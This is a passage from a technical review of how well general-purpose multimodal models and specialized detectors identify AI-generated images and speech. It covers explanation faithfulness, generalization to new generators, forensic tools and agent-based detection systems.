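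Claims about low-level artifacts are even harder to check. A person can't see whether the noise in a picture is "inconsistent with a camera sensor", so checking this requires a measurement, such as Farid's Fourier transform. A model may also detect a trace that it can't describe, as fingerprint examiners seem to do, and so give wrong reasons for a correct verdict. Its stated confidence isn't a reliable check either, since the models tested on SLED-1400 were less accurate when they were most confident.

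Some developers build detectors whose verdict depends on the explanation. *DF-CBM* (Tsoumplekas, Vanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that first scores a short list of named flaws in particular regions of the face, then bases its verdict on those scores. Users can change one score and see how the verdict changes, whereas with a general-purpose model they have to change the image.

### Removing or transplanting the artifact

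Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) tried this with everyday objects in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They treated each explanation as a hypothesis, edited out the things it cited and checked whether the answer changed. They found large gaps between what the models cited and what affected their answers.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to eight open models and more than 5,000 pairs of images. An AI editor removed one object, such as a backpack, from each picture. The researchers measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted and whether the explanation mentioned the object. If explanations reflected what influenced the answers, they would mention an object more often when removing it caused a large shift. The correlation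 was weak, averaging 0.30 and 0.26 on the two datasets when models answered before explaining, and 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned first.

As a control, the study also had the editor process the picture without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, this shifted its probabilities by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.096 when an object was removed. More than a third of the apparent effect could therefore come from the editing itself. This problem would be worse in forensic tests, because an AI editor leaves its own generation traces.

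*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested heat maps that show which regions seemed important to specialized detectors, by removing each region and measuring how much the detector's score changed. Across 20 generators, the maps were much more faithful where the detector was good at catching fakes (a correlation of 0.94), and they carried no useful information where it could not detect them. If the same is true of written explanations, they will be least reliable for the generators whose fakes a model is worst at detecting.

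These results suggest a direct test for general-purpose models. An evaluator takes a fake that the model flagged because of a particular flaw, then makes one copy without the flaw and a control copy with a similar edit elsewhere. The evaluator also adds the flaw to a real photograph and makes a control copy of that photograph. The model judges every version in a separate conversation. If P is the probability that it answers "fake", then

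removal effect = P(control copy of the fake) − P(fake without the flaw)

transplant effect = P(photograph with the flaw) − P(control copy of the photograph)

If the model answers "fake" for 75% of control copies and 30% of copies without the flaw, the removal effect is 45 percentage points. The evaluator must also record whether the explanation still mentions the flaw after its removal.

| Effect of removal on the verdict | Mention of the flaw | Likely interpretation |
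|---|---|---|
| Large | Disappears | The verdict and the explanation both depend on the flaw |
| Large | Remains | The verdict depends on the flaw, but the explanation does not |
| None | Disappears | The model perceived the flaw but did not need it for the verdict |
| None | Remains | Neither depends on the flaw |

A fake may have several flaws, so removing one may not change the model's verdict even if the model relied on it. Copying the flaw into a real photograph helps, because the photograph should have no other signs of generation. Comparing probabilities instead of verdicts also helps, because a cautious model may become less confident that an image is real but still answer "real".

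Pandey's autoencoder copies of real photographs already contain transplanted low-level artifacts. To remove a periodic artifact, an evaluator could erase its spikes from the image's Fourier transform and convert the result back. A specialized detector should confirm that each edit worked. If a model then calls a copy fake because of "overly smooth skin" but gives the same verdict and reason for the original photograph, its explanation is not evidence that it saw the artifact. If it flags many more copies than originals but cites the lighting, it has probably detected the artifact without being able to name it.

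## Do specialized detectors do better, and when do they fail?

Specialized detectors can pick up traces that a general-purpose model misses or can't describe, often because the traces are invisible or have no name. But these detectors depend heavily on their training examples, so they tend to fail when a trace is new. The evidence broadly supports this contrast, although few studies test both kinds of model under comparable conditions.

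### How image detectors find a trace

Many detectors first remove most of the picture's content and pass only the residue to a classifier. NPR, for example, subtracts neighboring pixels from each other to expose how a generator enlarges its images. Suppose a generator enlarges a row of brightness values 50, 90, 40 by repeating each one, giving 50, 50, 90, 90, 40, 40. The difference within each pair is zero. A photograph might have 50, 57, 90, 84, 40, 46, with differences of 7, −6 and 6. Real generators filter the enlarged image further, which makes the pattern fainter, so the classifier has to learn it from examples.

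A second generator might fill the gaps with averages instead, giving 50, 70, 90, 65 and so on. The differences within each pair are then 20 and −25, so a classifier that has learned to detect zeros finds none. Cropping one column from the first generator's image also removes the zeros, because the pairs become (50, 90) and (90, 40). JPEG compression weakens the pattern too, by slightly changing many pixels.

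Other detectors use reconstruction error. They pass an image x through a generator's own machinery, which returns the closest version R(x) that it can produce, and measure the difference:

E(x) = average of |x − R(x)| over all pixels

An image from that generator should come back almost unchanged, while a photograph should change more. Suppose the generator can produce only pixel values that are multiples of 4. Its own pixels (120, 124, 116) come back exactly, with an average error of 0. A photograph's pixels (121, 125, 115) come back as (120, 124, 116), with an average error of 1. A new generator that produces only multiples of 5 might make (120, 125, 115), which has an average error of 0.67, closer to the photograph's error than to the first generator's. If compression adds 1 to each of the first generator's pixels, their average error rises to 1, the same as the photograph's.

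This suggests that reconstruction should work best on images from generators similar to the one doing the reconstructing. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, provides some support. In its tests, reconstruction cues transferred much better to images from diffusion models than to those from GANs.

A detector can also learn to rely on traces unrelated to image generation. *Mirage* (Sharma, Garg and Toshniwal, 2025) excludes the reconstruction detector DIRE from its comparison because all of DIRE's real training images were JPEGs and its fake ones were not. Such a detector may treat signs of compression as evidence that an image is real, and saving a fake as a JPEG could then help it pass as real.

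### When the generator changes

Classifiers on frozen general encoders, such as those of Lee and colleagues, form a third group. *DetectZoo* reports that detectors based on CLIP, and hybrids that add low-level cues, generalize best to unseen generators. But using a general encoder does not guarantee that a detector will generalize well. UnivFD, an early CLIP-based detector trained on GAN images, is one of ten detectors that Wu and colleagues ran as released on AIGIBench, which has 25 groups of fakes. The table shows six of them.

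| Detector | Real images passed | GAN fakes caught | Diffusion fakes caught | Online fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 95% | 66% | 15% | 24% |
| PatchCraft | 72% | 99% | 58% | 6% |
| NPR | 91% | 95% | 81% | 8% |
| DRCT | 39% | 84% | 90% | 89% |
| DDA | 94% | 79% | 72% | 37% |
| D³ | 87% | 89% | 85% | 39% |

NPR flagged 7.5% of the online fakes and 8.8% of the real images, so it could not separate them at its standard threshold. DRCT did better, but its d′ for online fakes was only about 0.9, and it flagged 61% of real images.

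Newer detector designs do better. On images from nine recent generators, including GPT-4o and several versions of FLUX, Cai and colleagues report averages of 62% for NPR, 67% for AIDE and 70% for DDA. Two specialized detectors built on modern vision encoders averaged 83% and 87%. NPR's scores ranged from 50% to 97% depending on the generator and the version of the test, so its average is a poor guide to its performance on most of the generators.

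Specialized detectors sometimes fail because the trace they look for is absent. A face-swap detector looks for signs that someone has pasted a face into real footage. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, points out that a generator such as Sora synthesizes the entire frame, so there is no swap to find. The survey also notes that developers can easily change a generator's settings, while a detector has to cope with every change.

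### Scientific images

*AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 general-purpose multimodal models with nine specialized detectors on images of the kind found in scientific papers. Its dataset contains 1,795 genuine panels from open-access biomedical papers and 8,210 forgeries made with 25 generators. Some forgeries are entirely synthetic, and others are real images with one region filled in or edited.

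The main task was to judge whether an image was genuine. General-purpose models had to choose between "entirely forged", "partly forged", "not forged" and "not sure". Eight of the nine detectors answered only real or fake, which is easier, while the ninth, SIDA, also distinguished full from partial forgeries.

| Judge | Type of answer | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Real or fake | 79.5% | 44.7% |
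| DDA | Real or fake | 74.2% | 67.1% |
| Denoising Trajectory | Real or fake | 73.7% | 65.4% |
| SIDA | Extent of forgery | 52.9% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Extent of forgery | 66.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Extent of forgery | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Extent of forgery | 51.0% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extent of forgery | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| People | Extent of forgery | 44.2% | 37.8% |

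AIDE was the most accurate detector, but it did slightly worse on both measures than always answering "fake", which would score 82.1% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 45.1%. DDA is the better detector. The other six, including SIDA, were 48–60% accurate. SIDA, which allows the most direct comparison with the general-purpose models, was less accurate than GPT-4.1 but had a higher macro-F1, which was calculated without the general-purpose models' "not sure" answers.

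Zhang and colleagues conclude that specialized detectors are biased toward calling unfamiliar scientific images forged, because their F1 scores were about 30 points lower for real images than for forgeries. But forgeries were much more common than real images, and that imbalance alone could produce the gap. A detector that correctly labeled 75% of both classes would have an F1 of 83% for forgeries and 52% for real images. Its macro-F1 would be about 67%, almost the same as DDA's.

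General-purpose models did best at deciding whether the text in an image showed signs of AI synthesis. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 84.7% accurate, compared with 76.1% for people. Malformed lettering is visible and easy to name, so this result is consistent with general-purpose models judging visible artifacts better than low-level ones, but the specialized detectors were not tested on this task.

GPT-5.1's widely quoted score of 48.80% is a composite, not an accuracy. It starts from the harmonic mean (0.521) of four numbers: the macro-F1 scores for judging authenticity (0.462), recognizing faulty text (0.764) and classifying the type of edit (0.483), and the share of images in which the model located every edited region (0.469). A penalty for marking too many regions multiplies this mean by √(1 − 0.1225), which gives 0.488. GPT-5.1 had the highest combined score of any model, although it was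 far from the best at judging authenticity.

Both general-purpose models and specialized detectors struggled with images from some generators. Averaged across models, accuracy was below 50% for 11 of the 25 generators and below 30% for four, including Nano Banana Pro. Small edits were harder to recognize than wholly synthetic images. GPT-5.1's accuracy in judging authenticity was 65% for diagrams but 35% for stained micrographs, which have dense textures and few regular shapes.

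Giving a model one similar image as a worked example raised accuracy at judging authenticity from 51% to 65% for GPT-5.1 and from 39% to 70% for Qwen3-VL-Plus. But it lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy at naming the type of edit from 60% to 27%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that specialized detectors are fragile under ordinary processing, while general-purpose models stay fairly stable. They give detailed figures for one specialized detector and one general-purpose model.

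| Processing | FakeShield, accuracy | GPT-5.1, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 51.0% |
| JPEG compression | 40.3% | 47.2% |
| Shrinking by half | 38.0% | 49.5% |
| Heavy blur | 36.7% | 24.2% |

Compression and shrinking, which mostly affect fine detail, hurt FakeShield much more than GPT-5.1. Heavy blur, which also obscures visible flaws, hurt GPT-5.1 slightly more. Compression also cut GPT-5.1's success rate at finding edited regions from 47% to 9%. FakeShield is a hybrid that includes a multimodal model, so we can infer little from these figures about detectors that use only residues.

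### Visible and invisible flaws

Sharma, Garg and Toshniwal tested the role of visibility more directly. Their Mirage dataset (unrelated to Asadi and colleagues' paper of the same name) contains 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images with small but visible flaws. They compared it with Chameleon, a collection of fakes that people find very hard to distinguish from photographs. The general-purpose model was Qwen 2.5 7B, and the strongest detector was CODE, which classifies images using features learned by contrasting real and generated examples.

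| Measure | Qwen 2.5 7B | CODE |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage, accuracy | 94.6% | 88.7% |
| Mirage, d′ | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Chameleon, accuracy | 62.0% | 71.3% |
| Chameleon, fakes caught | 15.5% | 76.8% |
| Chameleon, real images passed | 96.9% | 67.2% |
| Chameleon, d′ | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The d′ values, calculated from the published rates, show the same reversal as the accuracies. But the d′ gap between Qwen and CODE on Chameleon is much smaller than the share of fakes caught suggests, because Qwen rarely labeled images "fake", while CODE often did and wrongly flagged a third of the real images.

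The result on Mirage favors Qwen because of how the dataset was built. The researchers asked a Qwen vision model to list the flaws in each generated image and discarded images with fewer than five. They then ranked the rest by how well CLIP matched them to a description of those flaws. A manual check of 1,000 images confirmed that nearly all had visible flaws, but the Qwen model being tested still had an advantage because a related model had already noticed those flaws.

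Newer general-purpose models have also narrowed the gap with specialized detectors on Chameleon. Qwen3-VL-8B was 81.4% accurate in Wu and colleagues' test, compared with the 71.3% that Sharma, Garg and Toshniwal found for CODE. The best specialized detector, DDA, scored 84.8%. Images that fool most people may therefore contain clues that a stronger general-purpose model can use.

### How speech detectors work

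King (2025) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that nearly all speech detectors extract features from a recording and pass them to a classifier. Some features are hand-designed summaries of the frequencies in the recording. Others come from large encoders that have learned the structure of speech from genuine recordings alone. Developers then train the classifier, and often the encoder, on clips labeled genuine or fake. King, a professor of speech processing, finished the literature review in March 2025 and made only minor revisions up to November 2026.

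According to King, training a detector on known fakes makes it too specific to the methods that produced them, and generalizing to unseen methods is the hardest problem. This problem arises even when a new method produces poor speech, so a method's novelty can matter more than how realistic it sounds.

Detectors also rely on accidental patterns in their training data. In the ASVspoof collections from 2019 and 2021, genuine clips tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end. A detector can score well by measuring those silences, but a forger can defeat it by adding silence to a fake. In another attack that King describes, researchers added noise throughout a fake or replaced its perfectly silent gaps with the sound of an empty room.

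One remedy is to model genuine speech closely and treat anything unusual as fake. If h(x) represents a recording's features and μ the center of genuine speech, the detector flags x when

‖h(x) − μ‖ > r

for some chosen radius r. This rule does not require the fake to resemble an earlier one. But it may also flag genuine speech with an unfamiliar accent or microphone, and it will miss a new fake whose features fall inside the radius.

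### Old detectors, new voices

*AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine existing detectors on about three million synthetic clips from 11 systems that turn text into speech and 10 vocoders that rebuild existing recordings. Each genuine recording has a matching fake from every system, so differences in the words can't explain the results.

A detector can do much worse on new fakes even when the genuine recordings come from the same source. XLR+SLS, which uses a large pretrained speech encoder, has an equal error rate of 7.5% on In-the-Wild. AUDETER's Celebrity set takes its genuine recordings from In-the-Wild but replaces the fakes. On the new text-to-speech fakes, the same detector's equal error rate averaged 35.8%.

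| Text-to-speech system | Year | Equal error rate of XLR+SLS |
|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 2022 | 10.1% |
| XTTS v2 | 2024 | 11.8% |
| ChatTTS | 2024 | 13.3% |
| CosyVoice | 2025 | 46.4% |
| VITS | 2021 | 47.5% |
| Spark-TTS | 2025 | 54.5% |
| F5-TTS | 2025 | 67.2% |

An error rate above 50% means the detector tended to score the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. Wang and colleagues note that detection is worse for more recent systems, but VITS, the oldest, was among the harder ones to detect. Detection depends on whether a system's traces resemble those in the training data. The error rate also varied by voice, from 25% to 64% across five voices from one system, OpenVoice.

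The genuine recordings also affect the result. PC-Dart, another detector, had an average error rate of 72% on text-to-speech fakes in the Celebrity set but 6% in a set based on recordings from the US Congress. The synthesis systems were the same, so PC-Dart's errors probably depended partly on how the genuine speech sounded. SAMO models genuine speech, as King proposes, but its error rate averaged 62% on the Celebrity set and 68% on the Congress set, so that approach did not solve the problem here.

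These figures are generous in one respect, because finding the threshold for an equal error rate requires labeled clips from the new system. A company facing an unknown system would have to use its old threshold, which might be far from the best one.

Wang and colleagues also trained separate detectors, each on fakes from one system. The one trained on Fish-Speech made no errors on that system's clips but had an error rate of 43% on F5-TTS. Detectors trained on a single text-to-speech system had average error rates of 9–17% on text-to-speech fakes in general and 44–50% on vocoder fakes, the latter close to guessing.

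### What broader training data can fix

Retraining XLR+SLS on AUDETER reduced its error rate on In-the-Wild from 7.5% to 1.9%. The genuine speech in the training data needed to be varied. When Wang and colleagues trained with all 21 systems but only one source of genuine recordings, the error rate was 12.1%. With two sources and the same training method, it was 4.2%. A smaller detector, RawNet2, improved only from 37.8% to 27.1%, so capacity matters too.

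More varied training data can also make a detector worse. Retraining raised XLR+SLS's error rate on another collection, DFADD, from 7.5% to 22.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to systems with unusually strong traces, which dominate training. When training a related detector, they held back the two most distinctive systems until a second stage. Its error rate on DFADD was 6.3%, compared with 27.7% after training on everything at once.

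*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same unevenness among current detectors. MoLEx had an error rate of 0.03% on In-the-Wild but 31.9% on ADD 2022, a Mandarin collection. The paper's own detector, built on a frozen Whisper encoder, had error rates of 3.1% and 1.9% on the same two datasets, respectively. A smaller version had an error rate of only 0.5% on fakes from commercial services absent from its training data, so a new generator doesn't always defeat a detector.

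The training data probably contributed more to the model's performance than the two additions Cui and colleagues credit. Without the additions, the same Whisper model had an error rate of 2.9% on ADD 2022, far below the 10.0% of the best outside system. It had trained on more than 600,000 fakes in English and Chinese. The outside systems used different or undisclosed data, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not strictly controlled.

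### Comparing the two on equal terms

Gushchin and colleagues made the fairest comparison for images, testing specialized detectors and general-purpose models on the same closely matched pictures. The table gives average AUROCs, which don't depend on how readily each judge flags an image.

| Type of judge | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors trained on the same dataset | 0.87 | 0.65 |
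| Detectors used as released | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| General-purpose models, zero-shot | 0.73 | 0.59 |

On clean images, general-purpose models and ready-made detectors performed almost equally. The specialized detectors had a clear lead only after training on suitable data, and common alterations such as compression and blur removed more than half of that lead. The general-purpose models in this comparison appear to be the stronger ones in the study, since the median for all the general-purpose models it tested was lower.

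Wu and colleagues compared general-purpose models with several detectors from 2025. They used 2,500 labeled images to choose the best of 168 prompts for each general-purpose model, but left the detectors at their original settings. Despite this disadvantage, the detector DDA had the highest average across six benchmarks, 85.0%, followed by D³ at 81.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B at 81.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B led by 11 points on WildRF, a set of images from the web, which partly offset its poor results on GenImage.

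AEGIS tests recent detectors but gives them different questions from the general-purpose models, and the Mirage study includes only one small general-purpose model. The detectors that failed in SLED-1400 were too old for a fair test. The accuracy of general-purpose models also depends on the generator, as Salamon and colleagues found with faces, though probably because some generators leave fewer visible flaws.

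Desai and colleagues tested current general-purpose models and the detector Pangram on the same text documents, but none of these image or speech comparisons includes general-purpose models that recent. AUDETER and the comparison by Cui and colleagues include no zero-shot general-purpose models, so they show how much the performance of specialized speech detectors can drop, but not whether a general-purpose model would do better on the same recordings.

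## Can training or tools supply what a general-purpose model misses?

A new prompt can change how a model uses its features, but it can't restore detail that the features lack. A tool can give the model a measurement or a new picture made from the original file. Training can change the features themselves, but it may also turn the model into a specialized detector.

### Prompting

In *Prefill-Guided Thinking for zero-shot detection of AI-generated images*, Kachwala, Singh and colleagues (2025) wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. Their main opening was "Let's examine the style and the synthesis artifacts". They tested three open models with 7–11 billion parameters on images from 16 generators and reported gains of up to 24% in macro F1. The table shows the macro F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two samples of 2,000 images.

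| Guidance | GenImage | DF40 (faces) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 44.5 | 42.3 |
| Opening: think step by step | 53.3 | 48.8 |
| Opening: examine style and artifacts | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Same instruction, placed in the question | 50.2 | 48.8 |
| Opening: examine the flaws | 54.1 | 40.0 |

The 24% is a relative gain and appears to be measured against the next-best method, since Qwen's gain over the plain question on GenImage is 46%. The wording matters a lot, as asking about "flaws" instead of "artifacts" made the model slightly worse on faces than giving it no guidance.

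Kachwala and colleagues think the opening works by delaying the model's verdict. With the plain question, Qwen's confidence was above 85% before it had written any reasoning, and its score soon stopped rising. With the opening, its confidence dropped partway through the answer while its score rose. Llama-3.2-Vision did not show this pattern.

A simpler explanation is that the opening lowers the threshold for saying "fake". Suppose a judge with a d′ of 0.8 catches 10% of fakes with 2% false alarms, which gives it a macro F1 of 43 on a balanced test. Lowering its threshold to the neutral point would let it catch 66% of fakes with 34% false alarms and raise its macro F1 to 66, although it would separate the classes no better than before. Qwen's improvement on GenImage is about this size.

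Prompts can also direct a model to visible flaws. *Towards Explainable Fake Image Detection with Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Ji, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combined six prompts about such things as shadows, finger counts and missing parts. GPT-4o reached 93.4% accuracy on 2,000 images, compared with 86.3% for the best human. The fakes came from generators such as StyleGAN, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 3. GPT-4o did much worse in the test by Salamon and colleagues, but that test used faces from newer generators and a simpler prompt.

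### Making an invisible trace visible

Forensic tools can analyze the original file before a model's software shrinks it. The model still can't recover lost detail by reasoning about the smaller version, but the tools' results give it a second source of evidence.

Error-level analysis looks for parts of a picture with different compression histories. It saves the picture again as a JPEG and maps how much each part changes. Suppose the compression rounds the strengths of the waves that make up the picture to multiples of 10. In an area already saved this way, a strength of 30 doesn't change. A pasted object might contain a strength of 34, which becomes 30 and leaves a difference of 4. But if the forger saves the whole picture at that setting before sharing it, the 34 has already become 30 and the object no longer stands out.

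Subtracting a smoothed copy of an image from the original leaves its noise residual. In a photograph, the residual includes a faint fixed pattern caused by small differences between the sensor's pixels. A pasted region interrupts this pattern, and a fully generated image lacks it.

The Fourier spectrum can reveal a repeating pattern that is much weaker than the noise, because the pattern's contributions add up across the image while the noise partly cancels out. For a wave of amplitude a in an image with N pixels and random noise of standard deviation σ, the height of the peak relative to the typical noise is

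(aN/2) / (σ√N) = a√N / (2σ)

A wave that changes the brightness by 0.1 levels is 50 times weaker than noise of 5 levels. In a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, its peak in the Fourier spectrum is still about ten times as high as its surroundings.

Full-resolution crops avoid the loss of detail from resizing. GPT-5.1, which normally shrinks a 12-megapixel photograph, could inspect it at full size in 24 crops of 768 × 768 pixels. The crops must come from the original file, since enlarging part of the shrunken copy doesn't recover the lost detail.

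The model's encoder still has to read any picture a tool produces. In *ForgeryVCR*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that raw tool outputs are hard for encoders to interpret, so they adjusted the colors and contrast first. They kept four of nine candidate tools: error-level analysis, a Fourier spectrum, a zoom and Noiseprint++, a trained network that extracts camera noise. They rejected some of the others because the maps were almost black or looked like static, which is easy to confuse with gravel or leaves.

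To see when extra tools stopped helping, the researchers trained a small model for each tool and counted an image as solved if any of these models got it right. The four chosen tools solved 87.8% of images, and all nine solved 88.4%. The 87.8% figure is generous, because four random guesses between two answers would include at least one right answer 94% of the time. The small gain from adding the other five tools is more informative, because it shows that they almost never succeeded where the first four had failed.

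### Tools without training

*Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced ForenAgent, which gives a model 12 forensic tools. The model receives an image, a question and instructions for using the tools. It replies with a tool call or a few lines of Python, for example to crop a region. An isolated environment runs the request and returns numbers or a picture, and the model then requests another analysis or gives its verdict. In one session, the trained agent filtered the whole image, cropped a suspicious region, and examined its fine detail and sensor noise. It concluded that the image lacked random camera noise and was therefore synthetic.

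The researchers gave the same tools to models without further training. The models had to label each image as authentic, synthetic or tampered, and the test had 700 images of each type. In the table, "fakes" means both synthetic and tampered images. The shares of fakes flagged and the d′ values follow from the published precision and recall.

| System | Three-way accuracy | Fakes flagged | Authentic images passed | d′ |
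|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | 32% | 96% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with tools | 65% | 81% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 22% | 97% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 54% | 78% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained without tools | 80% | 90% | 78% | 2.1 |
| UnivFD, trained | 81% | 95% | 96% | 3.4 |
| ForenAgent | 90% | 93% | 95% | 3.2 |

Both untrained models were much more accurate with the tools, but mainly because they labeled more images as fake. Neither got noticeably better at telling authentic images from fakes. An unfamiliar noise map may look suspicious whether or not the image is authentic.

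A general-purpose model can also use trained detectors as tools and weigh their reports. In *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors on every image. A separate agent checked whether each detector suited the image, so that a face detector's score wouldn't count for a picture without a face. A judge model then saw the image and the remaining reports and gave a verdict.

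They tested this on 200 images from sources that none of the detectors had trained on. A fixed formula for combining the scores caught every fake but passed only 7% of authentic images. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the system caught 95% of fakes and passed 47% of authentic images. With GPT-5, it caught 86% and passed 82%, which raised overall accuracy from 71% to 84%. But d′, which measures how well a judge separates fakes from authentic images apart from any bias toward one answer, rose only from about 1.6 to 2.0, so much of GPT-5's advantage came from accepting the detectors' alarms less readily. Every version used the detectors, so the results don't show how much GPT-5 perceived in the images itself.

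Written instructions can also improve with experience. In *FACT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 used eight signal measurements and five trained detectors to examine labeled images, then revised its own instructions after seeing its mistakes. The system kept a revision only if it raised accuracy on a separate batch. On 900 images, half of them from nine recent generators excluded from training, GPT-5.1 scored 50.8% when it judged the images directly and 75.1% with the tools and revised instructions.

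This is a large gain, but a simple majority vote of the five detectors scored 75.3%, and the best single detector scored 76.9%. GPT-5.1 had gained the detectors' information without adding any of its own. Chen and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, first on records of such investigations and then on its own attempts, and it scored 82.4%.

### Training a model to use tools

ForenAgent itself is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the researchers trained in two stages. In the first, it imitated investigations by GPT-4.1, which the researchers kept only if the verdict was correct. In the second, it attempted each image eight times and received a reward for correct answers, valid code and sensible tool use, such as analyzing a region it had just cropped. Training then favored the better attempts, using

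A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

where R is one attempt's reward. If two of the eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful ones get a score of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

The full system was 89.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% without the first stage and 81.4% without the second. The same base model scored 79.7% after training on the images without tools. The tools may not account for the whole gap of about 10 points, because the two models were trained on the same images but not necessarily by the same amount. UnivFD was as good as ForenAgent at telling authentic images from fakes, and ForenAgent's advantage on this test was mostly in telling synthetic images from tampered ones.

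ForgeryVCR offers a cleaner comparison because its versions with and without tools were trained on the same data for the same number of steps. It is built on Qwen3-VL-4B and detects and locates edits in photographs. For each training image, Wang and colleagues kept only the tools that had improved on the results of a model without tools. They removed the 22% of tampered images that no tool could help with, to avoid teaching the model to invent evidence. The table shows average accuracy on eight collections.

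| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools | 75.6% |
| Zoom only | 69.8% |
| Forensic maps only | 77.0% |
| All tools, arbitrary order | 75.5% |
| All tools, best order | 79.3% |
| Tools chosen by the trained model | 82.6% |
| Chosen tools plus written reasoning | 77.1% |

The tools added 7 points, but only when the model had learned which to use. Running all of them in an arbitrary order was no better than using none. Zooming hurt performance on its own but helped when combined with the maps, probably because the maps showed the model where to look. Written reasoning lowered accuracy with tools and, in a separate test, without them. Wang and colleagues argue that words describe such traces too coarsely and lead the model to invent details, as Qwen3-VL-8B seemed to do with squiggles.

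A record of tool calls also lets a person rerun the measurements. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) makes such traceable evidence a main aim of its agent.

### Adding new features to the model

Training can also change what the encoder extracts, but it may damage the model's other abilities. *Deep Residual Injection for Full-Spectrum Forensic Signal Perception* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with autoencoder copies of photographs, like Pandey's. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the copies about 81% of the time at every depth. The researchers consider this poor, but chance is 50%, so much of the trace must survive encoding.

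Light fine-tuning with LoRA did not teach the model to detect the copies reliably. Training all of the language model's weights did, but its score on BLINK, a multiple-choice benchmark of visual perception, fell from 55% to 4%. Guessing would score far more than 4%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers, and its perception may have declined less than its score did.

The researchers' own system, Deep-VRM, leaves the original encoder and the first 15 layers of the language model unchanged in its main training stage. A second copy of the encoder learns to extract generation traces. Just before layer 16, the system combines the two sets of image features:

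h′ = 0.5h + 0.5v

Here h holds the features from the unchanged layers, and v holds those from the second encoder. The later layers then learn to use the mixture. A version trained only on the copies still scored 55% on BLINK.

Across four benchmarks, five general-purpose models averaged between 50.6% and 68.7%. Forensic-Chat, an earlier multimodal model trained for forensic work, averaged 88.75%, and Deep-VRM averaged 93.28%. The general-purpose models were small and came from older families (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL), so the gap is weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026.

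The researchers also trained other systems on Deep-VRM's data and tested them on a slightly different set of benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA averaged 72.0%, the specialized detector AIDE 85.3% and Deep-VRM 93.0%. Deep-VRM averaged 89.3% when the second encoder's features entered at the start of the language model instead of at layer 16. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from having a second, trained encoder, and about 4 points came from where its features entered.

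### Is the result still a general-purpose judge?

If a general-purpose model is one not trained for the task, ForenAgent, ForgeryVCR and Deep-VRM are specialized detectors built on general-purpose models. GPT-5 in Li and colleagues' system still counts as general-purpose, but it relies on seven specialists. All these systems may share the specialists' weakness on unfamiliar material, as the fine-tuned audio models did.

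ForenAgent's main test used the same generators as its training data. On a separate collection, SIDA-Test, every system in the table did worse.

| System | Main test | SIDA-Test |
|---|---|---|
| ForenAgent | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained without tools | 79.7% | 72.9% |
| Effort, a specialized detector | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| UnivFD | 81.1% | 61.1% |

ForenAgent remained the most accurate, but its accuracy fell about as much as that of the model without tools, and more than Effort's. The tools therefore raised accuracy without making it more stable.

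ForgeryVCR was 92% accurate on CASIA v1, a collection closely related to its training data. It scored 78% on CocoGlide, where AI had filled in parts of the pictures, and 69% on the Korus collection. It averaged 82% across all nine test sets, compared with 75% for TruFor, the best specialized detector, which the researchers had retrained on the same images.

Deep-VRM performed well on several new generators. It scored at least 99% on images from Nano Banana, which was not in its training data. On images from Flux Kontext, it scored 97% in one version of the test and 80% in another. It scored 84% and 90% on two collections from social media. Unfamiliar processing may therefore reduce its accuracy as much as unfamiliar generators do. These tests did not include Gemini-3-Pro-Image or GPT-Image-1.5, two of the hardest generators in Tan and colleagues' study.

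Using a coding agent as the judge is one way to keep the judge general-purpose, because the agent can write its own analysis programs. *Solve Vision with Code* (November 2026) studied such agents on visual reasoning tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code measured pixels an average of 3.3 times per task and checked its own output on 94% of tasks, while OpenAI's Codex checked its output on only 14%. These were not forensic tasks, and none of the forensic studies above tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

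An agent with access to the original file could compute a Fourier spectrum without a ready-made tool, but it would still have to interpret the result, because real photographs can also have peaks in their spectra. To judge whether a peak is suspicious, the agent needs to compare the image with photographs known to be genuine, ideally from the same kind of camera and with the same compression.

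## When is a general-purpose model enough, and when is a specialized detector needed?

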